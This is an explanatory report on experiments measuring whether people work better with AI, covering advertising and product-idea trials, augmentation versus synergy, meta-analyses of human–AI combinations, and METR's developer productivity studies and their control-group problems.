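After random assignment, Ju and Aral also excluded 83 sessions, or 14% of the human pairs, because one person dropped out or ran out of time. The AI arm had no comparable exclusions, because an AI partner doesn't leave. The remaining human pairs, in which both people stayed to the end, may have been more motivated than average. If so, the exclusions made the human pairs look better than they would have if every session had counted.

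### Better text, worse images and similar clicks

About 1,200 other people rated the ads on seven-point scales. Ads by human–AI pairs scored 0.33 points higher for text and 0.13 points lower for images. Raters said they were about equally likely to click on either kind.

Part of the advantage in text may come from people with an AI partner leaving fewer ads unfinished, which is useful but a different skill from writing well. The raters judged whether the text was "present, clear, relevant, and engaging", and people with an AI partner completed the headline, main text and description 15 to 17 percentage points more often. If a missing element lowered an ad's rating by two points, a 16-percentage-point gap in completeness would by itself produce a difference of 0.32 points. The two points are a guess, but not an extreme one on a seven-point scale.

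The standard errors for these ratings account for several people rating the same ad, but not for each pair making about six ads on average, which probably resemble each other. Even if all of a pair's ads were equally good, the standard errors would be only about 2.5 times as large, and both differences would probably remain significant.

Ju and Aral measured how similar the ads were by using a model to turn each ad's text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculating how far each ad was from the average for its arm. Ads by human–AI pairs were significantly closer to their average. The AI-assisted proposals at P&G were also more alike. However, unfinished ads may have made the human pairs' work look more varied than it was.

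Between January and February 2025, Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X. Users saw them 4.9 million times and clicked 7,546 times, a rate of about 0.15%. Ads by human–AI pairs and ads by human pairs didn't differ detectably in click rate or cost per click.

Ju and Aral's explanation is that the strengths of the two kinds of pairs offset each other. Ads with better text got more clicks, and ads with better images cost less per click. A simpler possible explanation is that the differences were too small to detect easily with 7,546 clicks, whether or not they offset each other. Each extra point of text quality was associated with a click rate 0.007 percentage points higher, or about 5% of the average. The text of the human–AI ads scored only a third of a point higher, which would bring them about 1.5% more clicks. Their weaker images would add about 4 cents to the cost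 of each click.

The analysis of clicks also holds the quality ratings constant, so its estimate for the type of pair leaves out any effect that works through better text or worse images, which is the effect an advertiser would most want to know. When Ju and Aral compare how long people spent reading the think tank's report after clicking, they also give a result without holding the ratings constant, and it too shows no detectable difference.

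### How people treated an AI partner

Ju and Aral didn't tell participants whether their partner was human, and they instructed the AI agent to pretend to be a person. But 94.5% of the people with an AI partner correctly identified it as an AI, while only 57.6% of those with a human partner correctly identified theirs as human.

People with an AI partner sent about 60% more messages and made less than half as many direct edits to the text. A smaller share of their messages was small talk, and a larger share was instructions. Those who left more of the writing to the AI submitted better text but fewer ads, and their ads were more alike. Ju and Aral didn't randomly assign anyone to delegate, so people who delegated a lot may have differed in other ways.

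In human–AI pairs, the share of messages that were about the task had little relationship with productivity. Going from no messages about the task to only messages about the task went with an estimated 0.5 more ads, which is close to zero. The article mistakenly concludes that these messages improved productivity in human–AI pairs, citing a figure of 4.69 ads. That figure is the difference between the relationship in human–AI pairs and the relationship in human pairs, where a larger share of such messages went with 4.19 *fewer* ads (4.69 − 4.19 = 0.5). The evidence for a relationship with quality is stronger. In human–AI pairs, more messages about the task went with better text and, less clearly, better images.

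People don't always work well with a partner they believe is a machine. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* reports a ring-navigation experiment in which a human expert secretly controlled the supposed AI. Teams with the "AI" fell further behind human-only teams as the task got harder. Steering through rings depends on anticipating a partner's movements, while in the advertising task a person could read the AI's draft and change it.

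### Does the AI's personality matter?

For the advertising experiment in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) instructed each agent to behave as if it were high or low on each of five standard traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A separate coin toss decided each trait, so there were 32 possible personalities. The results for "an AI partner" are therefore averages over all 32, including some unsuitable for a product.

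Participants had filled in a short personality questionnaire, so Ju and Aral could test 25 combinations of a human trait with an AI trait. The worst combination was an extraverted person with a conscientious AI, which lowered the overall rating of the ads by 0.39 SD. Conscientious people did worse with an agreeable AI (0.29 SD), and neurotic people did worse with a conscientious one (0.26 SD). All three results remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

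The effects would be much smaller for most people, because the model compares the lowest possible score on a human trait with the highest. Participants' extraversion scores had a standard deviation (SD) of only about a fifth of that range, so someone 1 SD more extraverted than average would lose roughly 0.08 SD from having a conscientious AI, relative to an average person.

Ju and Aral assigned personality once per pair but analysed individual ratings, more than 20 per pair. Unless the analysis fully allows for the similarity between these ratings, its p-values will be too small. The instructions changed the agents' behaviour only slightly, by 0.12 to 0.17 SD on measures of their language. The results also didn't follow a simple rule such as "similar partners work well together" or "opposites do", so Ju and Aral couldn't have predicted the bad combinations. A company would be unwise to match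 its staff to AI personalities on this evidence, particularly with a different model.

Other research also suggests that the AI's manner can matter, though not consistently. Yan and colleagues' experiment replaced one or two members of three-person groups with AIs, which generally made no significant difference to how much individuals improved at the task. The exception was an analytical task on which people in groups with one contrarian AI improved by 0.88 SD more than people in all-human groups. Contrarian AIs also made the discussion worse, so a group may benefit from a member it doesn't enjoy working with. However, this was only one of many comparisons, and it would be surprising if such a large gain held up.

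### Telling teams how to use the AI

Employers can give staff rules for using a model more easily than they can change its personality. In the experiment at Gap by Farach and colleagues, some pairs had to follow a protocol in which Copilot drafted their plan from the transcript of a call. They scored about five points lower, out of 22, than pairs who used Copilot as they liked.

GPT-4o-mini, a language model, graded the documents and tended to give longer ones higher marks. Pairs who worked freely wrote 740 words on average, while those who followed the protocol wrote 454. Adjusting for length reduces the gap from 5.0 points to 3.3. This may overcorrect, because a pair that runs out of time writes a shorter and worse document.

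The missing documents are a further problem, because pairs with the protocol were much more likely to submit nothing. Farach and colleagues therefore calculated *Lee bounds*. They removed documents from the arm with fewer missing ones until both arms had the same submission rate, removing the best documents in one calculation and the worst in another. The protocol lowered scores by 3.3 points in the first calculation and 7.0 in the second. The method assumes that the protocol never caused a pair to submit a document it otherwise wouldn't have, which seems reasonable here.

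Much of the harm seems to have come from pairs' difficulty in following the protocol. Of 62 pairs in the protocol arm that submitted a document and described how they had worked, 23 hadn't managed to meet and 17 had met but used Copilot separately. The 22 that followed the protocol averaged 12.5 points, well below the 17.2 of pairs in the other arm that gave the same information. These 22 weren't a random group, so their scores don't show what the protocol would achieve if everyone followed it. For an employer, the average over all 97 pairs is probably more relevant, because its own staff would also miss calls.

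In the individual task that followed, people given the "thought partner" training did better than those given ordinary Copilot training only if people who submitted nothing are left out. Among those who submitted a document, 77% of the "thought partner" group got full marks, compared with 62% of the ordinary training group. But only 87 of the 194 people in the first group submitted one, compared with 123 of 194 in the second. Of everyone assigned, 67 of 194 (35%) in the first group and 76 of 194 (39%) in the second got full marks.

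Li and colleagues found almost no difference in average quality between teams that shared one AI assistant and teams whose members each had their own, but their experiment was too small to show that the choice doesn't matter. If the 122 teams were divided evenly between these two conditions and a human-only one, each had about 41 teams, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. Until someone runs a larger trial, employers might as well choose based on cost and convenience.

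### Where the results agree

Three of the experiments (P&G, Li and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues) randomly assigned teams to work with or without an AI assistant. Teams with AI did better on average in all three, though the gain for pairs in the P&G experiment wasn't significant. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, creativity rose when teams had the AI during brainstorming. The teams in all three experiments produced ideas or plans in a short session, and experts or other people judged the results, so we can't infer much from them about a support team that has to solve cases correctly for months.

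The experiments had conflicting results on whether one person with AI can replace a team. At P&G, individuals with AI scored slightly higher than pairs without it. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, individuals with AI scored lower than human-only teams of three to five people. The P&G result is more reliable because Li and colleagues didn't randomly assign who worked alone. However, it applies only to replacing one colleague.

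It is also unclear whether adding people helps once a team has AI. At P&G, pairs with AI scored only 0.02 SD higher than individuals with AI. The confidence interval for that difference is about −0.20 to 0.24, so a second person might have added nothing, or as much as pairs normally gain over individuals. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) reports that larger teams were less creative, whether they were made up of humans or GPT-4.1 agents. None of its teams combined humans and AI as P&G's did, so it doesn't show whether adding people helps hybrid teams.

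### How much do old models limit the evidence?

The P&G and advertising experiments both used models from 2023 and 2024, so some of their findings are probably out of date. The clearest case is the weak images, which Ju and Aral attribute to GPT-4o's poor judgement of pictures. They expect later models to do better. The size of the performance gain may also have changed. *The Cybernetic Teammate* describes its effect sizes as a guide to the direction of the effect, not as precise estimates for future models.

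Users have changed as well. P&G's participants had little experience of prompting, and the article suggests that its results may therefore understate the AI's benefits. It is plausible that skilled users gain more from AI, but they could also benefit less from a teammate if they can get most of a colleague's contribution from the AI.

A better model doesn't necessarily help teams more, because people still have to agree on what to do with its output. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI*, published in November 2026, describes a test in which 12 researchers in three teams had 100 minutes to produce a paper using tools that included Claude Code, an agent that can write and run programs. All three teams reported that the AI produced material faster than they could check it. Observers logged 33 exchanges with the AI and recorded a decision about its output in only six, though they may have missed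 some decisions. One team stopped using AI to design its experiment, and a participant wrote that AI was a multiplier "for personal work, not team work".

This pilot had no control group, so it can't show whether the teams would have done better without AI. The short deadline alone may have caused the same problems. The pilot does suggest what a trial of current agents should measure, such as how much of the AI's output at least two people have checked, and how often team members know what their colleagues have asked it to do.

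No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned human teams to work with or without the AI agents of late 2026. Cost is one likely reason. *The Cybernetic Teammate* estimates that a workshop for about 800 professionals costs more than $1 million. A trial able to detect a lift of 0.147 SD would need 725 pairs in each of two arms, or 2,900 people, and would cost over $3.6 million at the same rate. Publication can also be slow. The final article on the P&G experiment appeared almost two years after the last workshop. A company that wants to know what a current agent adds to its teams will probably have to run its own trial, and will need fewer teams if it adjusts for their earlier results.

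## Does a team with AI do better than the AI alone?

A positive lift shows that people do better with the AI than without it, but the team may still do worse than the AI alone. In the earlier example of complaint plans, AI raised the pairs' average from 58 points to 64. If the AI alone would have averaged 70, the company would get better plans by using it without the pairs. Neither the P&G trial nor the advertising experiment had an AI-only arm, so their results can't rule this out.

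Two measures keep these questions apart. If T is the average result of people with AI, H that of people alone and A that of the AI alone, then

augmentation = T − H

synergy over the best member = T − max(H, A)

Augmentation is the lift over a control group that works without AI. Synergy is the hybrid team's score minus the score of whichever member does better alone. For the complaint plans, the hybrid team scored 64, people without AI scored 58, and the AI alone scored 70, so augmentation is 6 points and synergy is −6.

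*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which the two measures give different results. Participants had to spot fake hotel reviews in one task and classify pictures of birds in another. Both tasks used the same interface and participant pool, and the AI was equally accurate in each.

| | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Augmentation | Synergy |
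|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

Participants would have caught more fake hotel reviews by copying the AI every time. Without the AI-only arm, researchers would have concluded that the AI was more useful for hotel reviews than for birds.

People could have reached the hotel result without judging when to trust the AI. Someone who followed it on a random 78% of the reviews and judged the rest themselves would score 55 + 0.78 × 18, or 69%. In the bird task, the same random mixing would give a score between 73% and 81%, so people must have had some idea of when the AI was wrong to reach 90%.

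Synergy is also slightly harder to estimate fairly than augmentation, because it compares the team with the higher of two averages. Suppose people alone and AI alone are equally good, and each arm has 25 plans with a standard deviation of 15 points. Each average has a standard error of 3 points, and the higher one will overstate the true level by about 1.7 points on average. A hybrid team that was as good as both would therefore appear to have a synergy of about −1.7 points. Running the AI hundreds of times reduces this bias to about 1.2 points, and only more human participants can reduce it further.

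### How a team can beat both of its members

On tasks with right and wrong answers, the gap between a hybrid team and the AI alone comes down to two numbers:

T − A = share of cases where the team corrects an AI error − share where it spoils a correct AI answer

The AI was wrong about 27 of every 100 hotel reviews. If participants corrected 8 of those errors but overruled the AI on 12 reviews that it had judged correctly, the team would get 73 + 8 − 12 = 69 right. The 8 and the 12 are invented, but the second number has to be 4 higher than the first because the team scored 4 points below the AI. The team's score can also be calculated from the score of people working alone, by adding the errors that the AI's advice corrected and subtracting the correct answers that it led people to change.

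Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive formal conditions for synergy. Synergy depends on whether people and the AI can identify and correct each other's errors, so it helps if they make different ones. If errors on the hotel reviews were independent, at least one of the two would be right about 88% of the time (1 − 0.45 × 0.27), and a team that always followed whichever was right on each review would easily beat both.

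In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues also found that when the AI was much better than the clinicians, people could stop correcting it, and the synergy disappeared. They call this a "dominance trap". Even attentive people find it difficult to improve on a very accurate AI. If the AI is right 97% of the time, a team that catches all its errors but wrongly overrules 4% of its correct answers will still do worse than the AI alone.

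### What the meta-analyses found

In October 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues published a *meta-analysis*, a study that combines the results of many others, in *Nature Human Behaviour*. It covered 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, which gave 370 effect sizes. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The results are in Hedges' g, which expresses an effect in standard deviations and corrects for small samples.

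| | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Synergy | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Synergy where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The AI usually helped people, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. In decision tasks people chose from a fixed set of options, and in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks is not, because only 34 of the effect sizes came from those tasks.

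In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it, which would explain the hotel and bird results. This is a hypothesis, since the experiments didn't assign anyone to be good or bad at the task.

These averages come from a period of research in which most of the AI systems tested were simple classifiers. The results also varied enormously, and 97.7% of the variation in synergy reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor forecast for any one workplace. Feedback may explain some of that variation. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same experiments and found that the few that gave people feedback tended to report positive synergy.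 Staff who use an assistant for months get at least some feedback, so short experiments may underestimate what they could achieve.

In October 2026, the same three researchers published a successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), that covers only generative AI. AI agents searched the literature, read the papers and extracted the numbers, and they will keep adding new studies. The first published run covers 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes. Augmentation was 0.53 SD (0.45 to 0.61) and synergy was −0.35 SD (−0.52 to −0.18).

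The pattern was the same for classifiers and chatbots, in two sets of studies with almost no overlap. But the synergy figure comes from only the 54 of 451 experiments that measured the AI alone, and those may differ from the rest. Leaving out eight outliers reduces the loss from 0.35 to 0.20 SD. For augmentation, smaller experiments reported larger effects, which can be a sign that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. The agents accept only peer-reviewed papers, so most of the models tested were probably well out of date by October 2026.

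The agents' reliability is also uncertain. A second agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading and found no wrong numbers in a sample of 30 papers. The researchers also checked small samples themselves, which they call a sanity check rather than a formal test.

*AutoAnalysis* found more synergy in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 meta-analysis had found only three experiments that set this division in advance, with an average synergy of 0.22 SD (interval −0.42 to 0.87). The newer evidence is stronger but is still a correlation, and the researchers tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests. A company could test the effect of dividing the work directly by randomly assigning some teams to split tasks with the AI and others to review everything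 the AI produces.

### Results with newer models

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested how much people could add to GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. The questions covered factual knowledge, long documents, difficult science and detecting deception. On the 952 test questions used for combining answers, the AI scored 68.9%, individuals recruited online scored 43.5%, and a majority vote of several people scored 49.9%.

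The researchers first combined the answers by rule, using the human answer when the AI's confidence was low. That raised the score to 69.3%, 0.4 points above the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect rule would have reached 77.8%. Their rule fell short of that because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

They then showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the AI was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the AI alone. The 9.9-point improvement is substantial, but the 0.6-point advantage over the AI alone is negligible on a test of 122 questions. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the questions that the AI alone answered correctly, which accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement. It rose by 5.3 points on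 the questions the AI got wrong, which was not statistically significant.

These participants were not experts, and a specialist might have caught more errors. Other experiments from 2026 did find synergy. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) tested how well people, a language model, and people advised by the model decided how much stock to order. All three had recommendations from a conventional optimisation program. People advised by the model scored 0.534 on average, about 10% higher than the 0.484 scored by the better of the other two.

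In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), groups that mixed people and AI agents averaged 87.8 on a creative search task. Groups of only Gemini 2.5 Flash agents averaged 65.3, and groups of only GPT-5.1 agents averaged 64.1. Groups that mixed the two models scored 72.8, so variety could explain about a third of the human–AI groups' 22.5-point advantage over the Gemini groups. Mixing these two models did not close the remaining 15-point gap.

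### Measuring what people can do with an AI

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, examined whether working well with an AI is a separate skill. They re-analysed ChatBench, a public dataset in which 667 people answered multiple-choice questions from a set of 396 in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone, then nine others with a chatbot chosen at random, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B (both from 2024). Participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer.

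Comparing people's raw scores would be unfair, since some drew harder questions than others. Riedl and Weidmann therefore used *item response theory*, a method that exam boards use to estimate the ability of candidates and the difficulty of questions at the same time. In their main equation, the probability of a correct answer is

alone: f(θ − β)

with AI: f(κ − β − γ)

where f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Here θ is the person's ability alone, κ is their ability with the AI, β is the difficulty of the question for people alone, and γ is how much harder the question becomes when the AI is available (a negative γ means that it becomes easier). If θ and β are both 0, the person has a 50% chance alone. If the same person has a κ of 1 and the question has a γ of −0.4, the chance with AI is f(1.4), or 80%.

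Three questions give very little information about one person, so the model pulls each person's estimate towards the average. This makes it useful for describing the whole group but not for ranking individuals. A version with separate abilities for working alone and working with AI predicted answers clearly better than a version with a single ability. The two abilities had a correlation of 0.34, or 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone, so people who did well alone tended to do well with AI but weren't always the best performers with it.

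People whose messages showed more awareness of what the AI might know or need to be told also did better with AI, but not when they worked alone. Another language model scored the messages for this awareness. Participants weren't assigned to write in a particular way, so the better results may just reflect clearer questions getting better answers.

### Did people do more than copy the answers?

People alone got 55.5% of the questions right, GPT-4o alone got 71% and Llama alone got 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's performance by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama raised it by 16. Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but by the definitions above they are augmentation, because they are measured against people alone. A 24-point gain would bring people's score to about 80%, which suggests a synergy of roughly 8 or 9 points over GPT-4o alone. People alone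 outscored Llama, so the 16-point gain from working with it is also synergy.

Copying can't explain the result with Llama, since Llama's answers were worse than people's own. A further test looked at participants who gave a provisional answer before they could consult the AI. In 1,395 cases, either the person or the AI was right, but not both. Someone who keeps their own answer 70% of the time, regardless of who is right, will keep 70% of their correct answers and adopt 30% of the AI's correct ones, for a total of 100%. Any other rate gives the same total if it doesn't depend on who is right. The actual total was 147%, so people could partly tell which answer to trust.

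People also improved on questions that the AI "could not solve alone", meaning those it answered correctly in no more than half of its solo attempts. The estimated gain would raise a person's chance of a correct answer from 50% to 69% on these questions, and from 50% to 80% on questions that the AI could solve. The improvement on the first group does not prove that the conversation produced something new, because an AI that is right 40% of the time can still supply the answer, and a person's way of asking may have drawn out better reasoning than the standard test did. On questions that both would probably get wrong alone, pairs did 4.6 points better than if they had always taken the more accurate partner's answer (interval 0.9 to 8.1). This is better evidence of a joint contribution, though the estimate depends on the statistical model.

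For contrast, Riedl and Weidmann applied their method to a 2021 experiment in which 1,621 people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was a classifier that showed an answer, its confidence and sometimes an explanation, and people couldn't talk to it.

| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | Logic questions |
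|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 87.7% | 81.5% | 58.2% |
| AI alone | 84.0% | 84.0% | 65.0% |
| People with AI | 91.2% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| Lift where the AI was right | +6.3 points | +11.3 points | +24.7 points |
| Lift where the AI was wrong | −10.9 points | −13.2 points | −14.2 points |

Even here, people with AI beat both people alone and the AI alone on all three tasks, so one-way advice can produce synergy too. This happened because people still caught many of the AI's errors, though they were right less often on those items than people working alone. On the book reviews that the AI got wrong, people alone were right about 81% of the time and people with AI about 70%. The advantage on the logic questions may not extend beyond the 20 questions in the test. When Riedl and Weidmann allowed for the choice of questions, the interval for that advantage ran from −2.1 to 9.9 points, which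 includes zero.

They conclude that conversation lets people gain even where the AI fails, while one-way advice doesn't. The contrast fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two experiments also used different tasks, participants and kinds of AI. Being wrong also meant something different in each experiment, since the classifier always showed the same wrong answer, whereas the chatbots might sometimes have given the right one. A trial that randomly assigned people to chat with a model or to see only its answer would isolate the effect of conversation.

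The order of the tasks probably made the AI's benefit look a little smaller than it was. Everyone worked alone first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results with AI. The experimenters had randomly assigned some people to do a second round alone before they got the AI, and those people did slightly worse in that round, probably because they were tired.

The multiple-choice format is a more serious limitation. Even a faulty explanation can let someone rule out an option, which helps a lot on a test with a few possible answers but very little when writing a plan for a customer. Another limitation is that the questions came from MMLU, a benchmark on which leading models scored over 90% by 2025. People working with one of those models could add less than 10 points to its score, however well they used it.

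### Which baseline should count?

When the AI alone does worse than people alone, as on tasks it can't finish by itself, max(H, A) equals H, so synergy and augmentation are equal. The choice of baseline matters only where the AI outperforms people, which it does on more and more tasks.

One view is that a team with AI should mainly be compared with the AI alone. If an organisation can get better results by using the AI without its staff, a large improvement over the staff's own performance is no reason to keep them on the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites as an example a 2024 trial in which physicians worked on diagnostic cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4, 74% for those without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. A hospital that looked only at the 2-point improvement might conclude that GPT-4 was of little use for diagnosis.

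People's advantage may also be temporary. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed an earlier experiment in which people with AI had beaten the AI alone. It found that they probably did better partly because they knew things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

The opposing view is that an organisation often cannot choose to use AI alone. The physicians' cases had already been written up, but in a hospital someone has to examine the patient and take responsibility for the treatment. For a team that must sign off the work anyway, the practical choice is whether to use the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as a useful measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons prevent full automation. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) describes a related argument by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who wants designers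 to treat AI as a powerful tool under human control, partly because this makes it clear who is responsible.

This argument is convincing about responsibility but weaker about checking. Requiring a person to approve every decision doesn't mean they will notice mistakes. Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. They also cite a 2022 survey of 41 policies that require human oversight of algorithms, which concluded that people are largely unable to provide the required oversight. An organisation that keeps people on a task to check the AI's work should measure how well they check it.

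But average accuracy can understate the value of a good check. Suppose the support company uses AI to decide 1,000 refund requests, and most wrong decisions cost $20 but a few cost $2,000.

| | AI alone | Staff with AI, who catch most big errors | Staff with AI, who miss them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 92% | 90% | 90% |
| Errors costing $20 | 75 | 99 | 95 |
| Errors costing $2,000 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
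| Cost of errors | $11,500 | $3,980 | $11,900 |
| Cost of staff time | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Total | $11,500 | $5,980 | $13,900 |

Synergy in accuracy is −2 points in both arrangements with staff, but the staff save the company over $5,000 in one and cost it $2,400 in the other. The company therefore needs to test the AI alone, even if it doesn't plan to remove its staff, and to score the results by what errors cost. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang, 2025) provides a statistical method for comparing people alone, AI alone and people with AI when people make the final decision.

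Large errors may be too rare to show up in a short trial. Margondai and colleagues suggest adding known errors to the AI's output and counting how many the staff detect. The company could add 50 bad refund decisions to the queue, count how many its staff catch, and block any they miss before money goes out.

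## Can a control group still work without AI?

Measuring lift requires some people to do the task without AI. That was easy in early 2023, when most people worked without AI anyway, but it has become harder as people have come to rely on it. Two trials with software developers, both run by the research organisation METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), show how quickly this happened. METR ran the first in early 2025 and began the second that August. By February 2026, it had concluded that the method no longer gave a reliable answer.

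### Slower with AI in early 2025

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. The developers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for each task.

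On AI-allowed tasks, developers could use any AI tool, or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On AI-disallowed tasks, they could use search engines but no generative AI. They had to define each task before the coin toss. This was because AI can lead people to write longer code or split one job into several, which would inflate a count of lines or finished tasks.

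The developers completed 246 tasks that took two hours on average. METR paid them $150 an hour, so their time alone cost about $74,000. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The unadjusted gap was 34%. Judging by the forecasts developers made before the coin toss, the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder, and the analysis corrected for this.

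Screen recordings suggest that most developers followed the rules. They used AI on about 84% of the AI-allowed tasks that the researchers checked, and the researchers found three cases of cheating in 54 recordings. If those shares held for all tasks, the formula for the effect on compliers gives a slowdown of about 24% from actually using AI.

The AI slowed the developers down even though they were free to ignore it, possibly because they misjudged when it would help. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They may also have cared about more than speed, as some said that working with AI took less effort. The trial itself may have encouraged some developers to overuse AI, but those who reported this were slowed down about as much as the others.

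Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five: excessive optimism about AI, the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, the projects' size and complexity, unreliable AI output, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. This part of the analysis split an already small sample, so it is only suggestive. The result also provides little evidence about beginners, new projects or later models.

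### The gap between felt and measured speed

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. For a task that takes an hour without AI, those figures correspond to 46 and 48 minutes, while the measured effect corresponds to 71. The 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists whom Becker and colleagues consulted were further off, predicting that AI would cut the time by 39% and 38% respectively.

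The developers were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take long. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 on AI-allowed tasks and 0.59 on the others. But they were wrong about the effect of AI, which is harder to learn from experience because nobody sees how long the same task would have taken under the other condition.

When AI was allowed, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI, checking its output or doing nothing visible. Work like this might feel faster because it is less tiring, though the trial didn't test that.

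The developers reported the measured times themselves, task by task, which could have biased the results. But they believed that AI was helping, so any bias would probably have made work with AI look faster than it was. A company that asks its staff how much time an assistant saves them could be told that it saves time when it actually slows them down.

### Why the second trial became unreliable

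*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), describes how METR repeated the experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, some of them from smaller and newer projects. They provided data on more than 800 tasks, each assigned by coin toss as before. METR now paid them $50 an hour.

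METR (2026) estimated that AI changed completion time by −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so neither result shows by itself that AI saved time. If the size and age of the projects had caused the slowdown in the first trial, one might expect AI to help more on smaller, newer projects. The estimated benefit was instead smaller for the new developers, but the intervals overlap so much that this difference could easily be due to chance.

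METR's main concern was that the data was missing some developers and tasks. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, though the lower pay probably contributed. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

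Other problems arose after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who used AI agents often worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some did the work to a different standard with AI, for example by writing more tests or documentation. Others said that agents had changed the kinds of task they attempted. This change is one reason time saved may differ from value gained. METR (2026) tried to capture that distinction in a later survey of AI users.

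### How missing tasks hide the lift

Imagine a developer with 20 tasks. Twelve are routine and take 2 hours with or without AI. The other eight suit an AI agent, and take 5 hours by hand but only 1 hour with AI. (These figures are invented.)

| What the developer does | Average hours without AI | Average hours with AI | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submits and finishes all 20 tasks | 3.20 | 1.60 | −50% |
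| Withholds six of the tasks that suit AI | 2.43 | 1.86 | −24% |
| Withholds all eight | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0% |
| Submits all 20, but never finishes a task that suits AI if assigned to do it by hand | 2.00 | 1.60 | −20% |

AI halves this developer's working time, but a trial without the eight tasks would find no effect. The comparison would still be fair for the tasks submitted, because the developer withheld the others before the coin toss, but it would give the wrong answer about the developer's work as a whole. The last row is worse because the developer drops tasks *after* the coin toss (attrition), so the estimate is wrong even for the tasks submitted.

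In the real trial, only some developers withheld tasks, and METR thinks that a minority of tasks were affected. But the bias could still be large compared with the estimates. If the missing tasks would have taken a fifth of the new developers' time, and AI would have cut the time spent on them by 60%, the developers' overall saving would rise from 4% to 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 60%, or about 15%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes further and describes the new data as suggesting "material acceleration" from recent models, which is a strong reading of two intervals that include zero. METR also bases its view on conversations with participants, but its first trial had shown how wrong developers can be about their speed.

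Developers turning down paid work because they would have to do it without AI is more convincing evidence than their opinions. But it shows only that they value AI, and they may value it because it makes work more pleasant, not faster. AI probably did save these developers time by late 2025, but the trial can't show how much.

### Keeping AI out of the control group

Other researchers have had trouble with contamination, in which people assigned to work without AI use it anyway. One of the 16 practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 contrasted this with drug trials, where control patients usually can't get the drug elsewhere. Someone in an AI trial who has internet access can open a chatbot in seconds.

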